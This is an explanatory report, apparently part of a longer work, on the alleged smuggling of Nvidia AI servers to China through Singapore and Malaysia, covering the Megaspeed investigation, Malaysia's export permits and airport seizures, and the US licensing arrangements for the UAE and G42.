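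Each count against Shi carries up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. For the companies, the maximum fine per count is S$1 million or twice the criminal benefit, whichever is higher. If a court took the servers' full value as the benefit, the maximum for the two companies together would be about S$258 million. Shi's lawyer said Shi was cooperating. The lawyer also objected to electronic monitoring, but the court ordered it. Fakti.bg notes that CNA and The Straits Times identify Shi as a Chinese national, while a short Reuters report calls him Singaporean.

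### Megaspeed from 2023 to the inspection of June 2025

Megaspeed buys AI servers, places them in data centres and sells computing services. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that it emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore. Megaspeed then bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, apparently to serve customers in China remotely.

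This business was not necessarily illegal, because US rules at the time generally did not restrict remote use. The legality of the purchases depended partly on whether the hardware stayed in the data centres and partly on who really controlled Megaspeed, since the chip rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. According to the Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which summarises a New York Times report of October 2025, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 because of doubts about how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the inspections said US officials were worried to find Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes,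 since someone could ship it elsewhere after the inspector left. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. The unopened boxes could equally have meant that the data centre was not ready to install the equipment.

Singapore's police and customs started their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. The home affairs ministry says no foreign government requested the investigation.

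In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month. On 24 June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers present and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US government describes as its chief executive. The US Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither government's account of the check includes the result.

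The Singaporean ministry says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed from the June check. But the New York Times reported that US officials had passed their concerns to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities after the September 2024 visit. The ministry spoke on the record, while the article's account of the inspections relies on unnamed sources. Both accounts could be true if US officials told a different part of the Singaporean government. If Singapore was warned in 2024, it had several more months to examine the company's shipments.

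Singapore's police interviewed Huang on the day of the check and impounded her passport. The ministry says she was a director and the managing director only from March to November 2023. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. After eight months, the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers concluded that they did not have enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February 2026 and left Singapore the same day. The US government had announced no charges against her by then, and Business Today notes that the government announced none in its statement nine months later either.

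### What Megaspeed ordered, and how many chips may have gone to China

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest of 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 in internal Megaspeed records that Reuters obtained. The $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The equipment orders that the newspaper itemises come to only about $2.6 billion.

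Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, recorded the biggest orders with Aivres Systems, a California company:

| Equipment | Units | Value | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 computing modules | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
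| H200 servers | 818 | $199 million | $243,000 |

Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023. The listing did not in itself stop Aivres, a related company in California, from selling servers to Malaysia. The GB300 order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Aivres filled the order, Nvidia's ban did not stop Megaspeed from buying through a server maker. Reuters could not establish which orders were filled or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some of them may have needed.

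The main customer in the published entries is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million a unit, slightly more than Speedmatrix's price for a GB300 module. The deposits were large enough to pay for similar hardware, though a person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that such prepayments were common in the industry.

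Apex also gained a legal claim on Megaspeed's assets. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024.

Some entries suggest that Megaspeed meant to rent out its servers. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". If these were the same machines, Speedmatrix bought them to serve Alibaba's company. Megaspeed also recorded large data-centre contracts in Malaysia, including one worth $897 million for 96 megawatts over seven years. It would have had little reason to sign them if it planned to send all its hardware to China. But the contracts do not prove that every server stayed where it was supposed to be.

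The Information, a US technology publication, reported that a network of companies moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, and linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to that network. The chips were H100s, H200s and some A100s, according to Outlook India. Reuters could not verify the claim. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that the Megaspeed records Reuters later reviewed do not show hardware reaching China or identify who finally used the computing power.

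The Information's figures imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, so a server costing $244,000 would contain about eight. The H100 and H200 servers in the table would then hold about 52,000 chips. Even if all of these had gone to China, they would account for little more than a fifth of the alleged 240,000. The rest would have to come from orders that Reuters did not itemise or from other companies in the supposed network. This rough comparison does not refute the allegation, but Megaspeed's known orders do not support a total close to that size.

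### Statements and sanctions in November 2026

The investigation became a political issue in November 2026 after reports that US authorities suspected Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless. The US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Singapore said it had never investigated Huang for espionage.

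In its statement of 12 November, Singapore's home affairs ministry said that police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom had been in Singapore since the investigation began. It also complained about the US response to its requests for help with Super Micro. The Singapore authorities had asked US officials at a meeting on 7 July 2025 to help get the company to cooperate, and police repeated the request several times from September, but they had received "limited information or assistance in respect of the company". Some later reports wrongly present this as a complaint about Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke more broadly on 24 November, saying that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming".

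The US Commerce and Justice departments published their own timeline on 17 November. In their *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), they said they did not usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate information. They promised to pursue any criminal conduct that "may have occurred". They announced no charges and did not specify which rules or products were at issue, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out.

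On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with six related companies, including Speedmatrix, Apex and Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata. BIS will by default refuse applications to supply them with controlled items, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own list 17 months earlier.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that BIS had left out the footnote it often uses to extend a listing to more foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesman rejected his criticism, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, as Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports.

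Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. Malaysia has opened a separate inquiry into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware to other countries.

### Why nobody stopped the trade sooner

Singapore says it could not see what happened to the servers after they left. In March 2025, Shanmugam said the authorities had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for help. The home affairs ministry later said police could not rely on companies' declarations in Singapore and had to check them against records in the countries where the servers came from and ended up.

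The explanation fits the difference between the two investigations. Aperia allegedly told its suppliers that it would use the servers itself and then sold 917 of them to two other companies. Singapore's police had access to invoices and bank records that could show such sales. In the Megaspeed case, the police have been trying to find out whether servers left Malaysia for another country, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. Most of the evidence for that would be abroad. This may be why prosecutors have charged five people in the first investigation and nobody in the second.

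US officials have not publicly answered Singapore's complaint. The State Department told The Straits Times it had nothing to add, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation did not reply. The Justice Department referred the newspaper to its announcement of the charges against Super Micro's co-founder (*Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Prosecutors with an open case may have been reluctant to share evidence about Super Micro, but the department did not give this as a reason.

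The US departments also did not explain in their joint statement why BIS had waited until November 2026 to restrict Megaspeed. Lack of proof does not fully explain the delay. A criminal charge would need evidence of what the company did, but BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, and US officials had suspected diversion since 2024.

Politicians in Washington blamed the Commerce Department. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said it had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list. He also blamed Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leakage through shell companies. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

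US policy towards China is another possible reason for the delay. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. This policy could explain much of the last year of delay, although no official has said that it did so in Megaspeed's case. It cannot explain why BIS did not act between the first suspicions in 2024 and October 2025.

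Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion. It says its policy is to comply with export controls and follow the government's lists of sanctioned and prohibited buyers. Those lists did not include Megaspeed before November 2026, so Nvidia's own "no sell" decision went beyond them. The company says it is completing a review of Aivres and has no plans to sell to it.

Wong said on 24 November that Singapore and the United States were trying to set up "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore would share information but still not enforce the US controls itself. Wong called this a complex task because Singapore does not have full information about where the chips end up.

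## Malaysia: permits, seizures and missing records

The servers in Singapore's first fraud cases went on to Malaysia, where Singapore's police could not follow them. Until July 2025, Malaysian officials had little reason to track them because the country's control list did not name advanced AI chips. That month the government began requiring permits to send the chips abroad. In 2026 customs officers seized more than 100 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, but in December the trade minister told parliament that his officials did not know who was importing the chips.

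### How the permit works

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced on 14 July 2025, in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), that all such movements needed a Strategic Trade Permit from that day. The ministry said it was closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list of strategic items, which always need a permit. In the meantime it relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all provision for unlisted goods.

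MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. It applies to anyone who intends to export or tranship the chips or bring them through Malaysia in transit, including freight forwarders and intermediary companies. They must notify the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days in advance. If the authorities allow the shipment, the trader then applies for a permit and attaches the manufacturer's export-control classification and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from.

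The second document ties the Malaysian permit to US law. A trader who wants to send a restricted Nvidia chip to China must show Malaysian officials a US licence, which Washington would almost certainly have refused to grant. MITI can therefore reject the application without deciding for itself whether the shipment breaks US rules.

The directive's main category also mirrors the US category for advanced computing chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. It covers any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, as well as some less powerful chips with a high performance density. Computers containing such chips are also covered. The ministry's announcement referred to chips of US origin, but the directive has no such limit, so it would also cover a chip with the same specifications designed elsewhere.

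*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a guide by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim, lists the penalties for failing to notify. A person who knowingly fails to notify faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.4 million), or both. A company can be fined up to RM20 million. All of these maximums are halved for an unintentional breach. The prison term is a serious threat, but the largest fine is less than half the value of the servers that customs seized in October 2026.

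The rule covers only chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. Importers need no licence, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The rule also does not cover sales between Malaysian companies or renting chips to a Chinese customer over a network.

### Whether Malaysia has a law against re-export

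The ministry said in 2025 that "all exports" of these chips needed a permit. But in November 2026, The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reported that the government had admitted it lacked specific laws to stop chips from being re-exported. The two statements seem to contradict each other because section 12 is worded much more narrowly than the ministry's announcement.

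Under the directive, an exporter must notify the secretariat only if he knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips will serve a "restricted activity". The Strategic Trade Act defines this as work that supports weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in such work. A Chinese company that wants servers to train a commercial chatbot fits neither description. Rahmat Lim concluded that, on a plain reading, an exporter who does not suspect a weapons use need not notify anyone. Baker McKenzie was unsure how closely the ministry would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

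In practice the ministry seems to ask for more. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* tells exporters to check a product against the technical specifications. If the product meets them, or if the exporter can't tell, the exporter is to email an assessment form to the secretariat 30 days before shipment. The secretariat emails back to say whether a permit is needed. This lets officials examine a shipment even when the exporter sees no connection with weapons. But the offence is in the Act, not the guideline, so a trader charged with skipping the form could argue that he had no reason to suspect a weapons use. Press reports up to the start of December 2026 mention no court ruling on this point.

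Megaspeed began buying Nvidia servers in 2023, and any chips that left Malaysia before 14 July 2025 did so before the directive existed. This may be one reason the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government was still examining whether existing laws could apply to re-exports that violated US restrictions (*Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*).

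Malaysia therefore has a permit requirement, but no law that forbids a re-export just because the United States does or because the buyer is Chinese. Adding the chips to the list of strategic items would close most of this gap, since exporters need a permit for listed goods whatever the end use. The ministry said in July 2025 that it was reviewing this step. A year later Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of its licensing measure, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) still classes the chips as unlisted. Malaysia cited Security Council Resolution 1540 among its justifications. The resolution supports controls on weapons of mass destruction, but not withholding chips from a Chinese cloud company.

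### The servers seized at the airport

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The shipment was worth about RM50 million (US$12.2 million), according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The declaration listed the servers as electric components. They had come from one Asian country and were due to go on to another without the required permit. Customs did not name either country, so it is not certain that the servers were bound for China. Investigators called in a Malaysian firm that had helped with the shipment.

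The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said officials believed a syndicate was behind this shipment and had made five smuggling attempts. In one of them, in June 2026, officers seized 72 servers in the same free trade zone. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values the seizures in all the linked cases at about $25 million.

The October servers were worth about $407,000 each. If the $25 million covers both shipments, the June servers were worth at most about $178,000 each. The October figure is also well above the roughly $244,000 listed in Megaspeed's records for a server with H100 or H200 chips. The October servers may therefore have held newer chips, although customs did not name the model.

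Malaysian customs had no offence to look for when SCOPE shipped centrifuge parts. In 2026 officers had two grounds for acting, a missing permit and a false description of the cargo. The directive warns that anyone who falsely declares the chips may face action under the Strategic Trade Act and other Malaysian laws. A false description is probably easier to prove than a missing permit, because investigators can compare a declaration with the contents of a crate without knowing who would have used the servers. Singapore's prosecutors rely on false statements for much the same reason. If the exporter had declared the cargo honestly and named a civilian buyer, the Malaysian officers would have had a weaker case, because they might have had to show that the exporter suspected a weapons use.

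The two seized shipments contained 102 servers, while the largest orders in the records of Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix total more than 6,500 servers with H100 and H200 chips. These orders are not proven deliveries, but they give an idea of how much hardware Malaysian officials would have to track, most of which would enter with accurate papers.

### The Gigabyte rack

In late 2025 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte shipped a GB300 NVL72 system, a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, to a customer in Malaysia. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the rack had been installed at a data centre in Shanghai linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US rules required a licence to send it there.

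Bloomberg identified the rack from serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that a local firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged the rack as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). A lender needs to know which equipment it can claim, which would explain why the documents included serial numbers. The loan is oddly large, since the average price of a GB300 module in Megaspeed's records is about $3.2 million. The firm may have pledged other assets, or the rack may have been worth far more in China, where no one could buy it legally.

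Gigabyte compared the serial numbers with its sales records. At a press conference on 30 November, its spokesman, Vincent Liu, said they matched shipments to the Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. He said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that Gigabyte did not know how it got there. Serial numbers can identify the manufacturer's customer and where the machine turned up, but not the companies in between or the route it took.

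Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary export permits and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell the system to restricted destinations, which are the usual precautions. It described the rack as a sample unit, The Rakyat Post reported, and later sent the same customer more small shipments. The agreement did not show Gigabyte where the rack was, and the company traced it only after journalists had found the numbers.

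The press accounts give no reason for Gigabyte's refusal to name the customer. Gigabyte had asked the customer for an explanation and had not yet established that the customer broke the agreement. The customer might have sold the rack to another Malaysian company that then moved it. Gigabyte was also under no official pressure to disclose the name, since it said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. Malaysia could not easily identify the customer itself, because it kept no record of who imported such systems.

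The evidence does not establish that the customer was Megaspeed. Newsbricks reports that Liu said the customer was not one of the seven companies Washington had blacklisted the week before, which would rule out Megaspeed and Speedmatrix. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was among its customers. Shipping records show that a Gigabyte unit supplied Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*.

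According to the same article, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the rack's size and weight would make it hard to smuggle, but it was evidently moved anyway. The rack reached Malaysia after the permit rule took effect, so if it left from there, it needed a permit under the ministry's announcement. The reports do not mention a permit application or give the date or port of departure. Without the date and port, Malaysian customs cannot say whether its officers let the rack through.

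The rack may not be an isolated case. Reuters found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise money. Many entries listed the same Shanghai data centre as the location. The total does not show how much of the equipment was subject to US export controls or how much had passed through Malaysia.

### Ministers ask for the importers' names

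The government's position changed quickly in November 2026. On the 10th, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later, he said the government would review whether the company had re-exported chips to China. On the 13th, his ministry added that it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out through Malaysia. He added that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but that Malaysia would cooperate.

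By March 2025 Singapore had asked Malaysia for help with its fraud cases, and US officials had reportedly raised concerns about Megaspeed. Malaysian ministers may not regard these contacts as "formal", or may regard them as being about other matters. But they did not need a foreign request to investigate a possible breach of Malaysia's own permit rule, which had been in force for 16 months.

Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them without using them there. He did not name the companies or say how many there were, but the pattern deserved investigation. US inspectors had the same worry about the unopened boxes at Megaspeed's data centre in 2024.

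By the end of the month the ministers were focusing on the lack of records. On 30 November Johari urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and the checks it had made on them. The next day he told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Officials wanted to put the names in a public registry so customs could monitor whether the equipment later left the country.

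The request is partly fair, because Washington was asking Malaysia to help enforce an American rule and the first sales in the chain took place outside Malaysia. But the US government may not have had a complete list either, because sales to Malaysian-owned companies had not needed its approval. Nvidia's records would also have gaps wherever its customer was a server maker. In the case of the rack, Gigabyte was the company that could name the Malaysian buyer. Asking the server makers might therefore produce more names than asking Washington.

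Malaysia could also collect the information itself. Johari said the government was drafting a law that would require data-centre operators to disclose their identities, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they had imported. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the law would let the government monitor how data centres use high-performance chips. The electricity figures could be a useful check, because a company that imported thousands of chips but drew little power would probably not be running them. But Johari described the law as applying to data-centre operators and large cloud companies. A trading company that imported servers and never put them in a data centre might not have to report anything, unless the government also introduced an import permit.

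### The data-centre industry and its Chinese customers

Malaysia has a large economic interest in how these rules develop. The Straits Times puts the capacity of Malaysia's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts. Approved data-centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 (0.4 percent of all approved investment) to RM95.8 billion, or about US$23 billion, in the first half of 2026 alone (43.9 percent). Including cloud projects, approvals reached RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Companies may not build all the approved projects. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports Johari as saying that 117 approved data-centre projects would receive notice of the US requirements once Washington had officially communicated them.

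People in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Nvidia tells its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer, but this would not bind other operators. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that mostly Western companies run the largest cloud facilities and use them mainly for their own needs. Even if that is accurate, Chinese customers could still account for a large share of the capacity at other facilities. Nobody can properly check the industry estimate or the minister's account while data centres do not have to report their end users.

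The November controversy stalled about half of the financing deals for planned data centres, according to bank executives who told The Straits Times that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost an eighth of its market value within a week as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. One banker said that nobody would lend to a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. Fear of losing credit may do more than the Strategic Trade Act to make operators check their customers carefully.

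The wider economic damage might be modest. In the Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption, with a quarter of current construction postponed, would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Malaysia could absorb a loss of that size, since its economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. CIMB's scenario does not include a permanent loss of Chinese customers, which could do more damage.

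Ministers have promised to comply with the US rules and have told data centres not to deal with the blacklisted companies. They argue that the industry should be protected because most of its work is lawful and Malaysia depends on trade. Amir pointed out that data centres provide ordinary cloud services as well as AI. David Black, head of the advisory firm BlackBox Research, warned that a total ban on chip exports would push US partners towards Beijing. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, suggested instead that Malaysia give MITI more powers and build domestic demand, so that its data centres would depend less on Chinese customers.

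Malaysia is prepared to help stop servers from leaving for China, but it has much less reason to stop Chinese companies from using them in Malaysia, because the government does not treat Chinese use of the chips as a problem in itself. Johari said there would be little reason to act against Speedmatrix if it had bought its chips for its own data-centre operations, even though its main recorded customer was a Chinese-owned company. On 1 December, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and producing chips in the country, according to HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*.

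## The United Arab Emirates: chip licences in exchange for security commitments

Unlike Singapore and Malaysia, the UAE had been under the US chip licence requirement since November 2023. Washington could therefore ask for something in return for its approval, and it pressed the UAE's leading AI company to give up its Chinese suppliers.

The licence requirement covered servers bound for the UAE because the country was already on a US list for missile technology concerns. BIS applied the 2023 chip rule to whole Country Groups, the lists into which the EAR sorts destinations, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. One of them was D:4, the missile technology group, which included the UAE.

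Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were holding up large licences for the Middle East during a national security review, despite the presumption of approval for local companies. Much of the concern about the UAE involved one company, G42.

### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an AI and cloud-computing company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and that officials feared American technology could reach China through G42. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company rejected the allegations.

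By then G42 was already moving away from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. G42's investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings. The public evidence that the hardware is gone consists mainly of statements by G42 and its partners.

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about security but did not publish the full terms. Reuters reported that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft could therefore avoid going to court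 in Abu Dhabi, but it would have to bring a claim against a company it partly owned.

Later that year BIS tried to turn this sort of arrangement into a general scheme. The data-centre version of its "validated end-user" programme let exporters ship to an approved operator without a separate licence each time. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers and security, and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026.

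### The agreement of May 2025 and the first licences

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI partnership centred on a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus that G42 would build. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with those of the United States, including protections against diversion. It also promised to invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

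The governments did not announce a number of chips. Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported a preliminary plan for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to US companies. The licences that followed were much smaller:

- Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration.
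- Microsoft also said that the Commerce Department had approved a further 60,400 A100 equivalents in September 2025, to be shipped as newer GB300 chips.
- The Commerce Department authorised G42 in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

These figures are in different units. A GB300 does several times the work of an A100, so G42's allowance provided far more computing power than Microsoft's second approval. But it was only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 would reportedly have received under the preliminary plan.

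### Approval by name in July 2026

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring individual licences for the main recipients. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July. BIS took the UAE off the missile technology list that had first brought it under the chip rule, removed it from a similar list for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies.

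Under BIS's usual policy, either the removal from D:4 or the move to A:5 would have ended the licence requirement for chips. BIS instead kept the requirement specifically for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients. The same list governs the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) licence exception, which lets exporters ship many other sensitive goods, including some military ones, without an individual licence.

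| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
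| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | No | BIS intends to review its chip and server applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | No | May apply for a licence or for approval |

Summaries of the rule differ on G42. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) includes the two UAE companies among those that can use STA. The rule's own table approves them only for advanced computing items, and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* describes their approval the same way.

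The rule explains the expiry date as a deadline for G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" or apply for approval through the ordinary process. BIS did not define what becoming a US company would involve. Incorporating in the United States would change little if the same people in Abu Dhabi still controlled the servers.

Other applicants ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, along with US security and foreign policy interests. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined". The rule does not mention the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences.

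### How the United States can enforce the bargain

Most approved companies are American, so US authorities have more direct power over them than over a trading company in Malaysia. US courts can reach Microsoft's executives, its records and most of its business. If a server disappears from a Microsoft site in Abu Dhabi, US investigators can demand an explanation from the company in Washington State.

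US rules are harder to enforce against G42. The United States can refuse to renew G42's approval, and Microsoft can put pressure on the company through its contract and its seat on G42's board. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, who can work with local authorities and check on shipments. The EAR's separate restrictions on end uses and end users still apply after approval, so an exporter who knew G42 would pass a server to a company on the Entity List would still need a licence.

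Washington's strongest threat is to withhold the next generation of chips, because a data centre needs new hardware every few years and the UAE has planned a campus that will need a great deal of it. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that the arrangement is purely administrative, so Washington can revise it quickly. The UAE belongs to none of the four main export-control regimes. In the firm's view, BIS has made up for this by vetting particular companies, whereas with most A:5 countries it trusts the state.

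But the July rule also removed some of the control that licences had provided. The 2025 approvals had chip limits, while the rule sets none for any approved recipient. BIS expected the wider changes for the UAE to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. That saves a modest amount of paperwork, but it also means that licensing officers no longer examine those shipments in advance.

The rule leaves the address column for G42 and Core42 blank and allows an approved company to receive goods at any of its addresses in the UAE. This matters particularly in a transshipment hub because an inspector cannot tell from the rule where the chips should be and would need the exporter's or the company's records.

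Second, Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* explains that only the ultimate consignee and all end users must be approved, not the purchasers and intermediate consignees between the seller and the data centre. A Dubai trading company could therefore buy the servers, or take delivery of them on their way to G42, without being vetted by BIS. If the trader sent them to China instead, it would break US law, but US officials might not find out until G42 complained that its order was missing. If the trader had invented G42's order, nobody would complain. The exporter could guard against an invented order by confirming it with G42 directly.

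### What the November 2026 rule provides for the UAE

On 19 November 2026 BIS extended the chip licence requirement to more countries. Law firms differ on whether the UAE is one of them. Holland & Knight list a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) list Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as the countries newly covered, but not the UAE.

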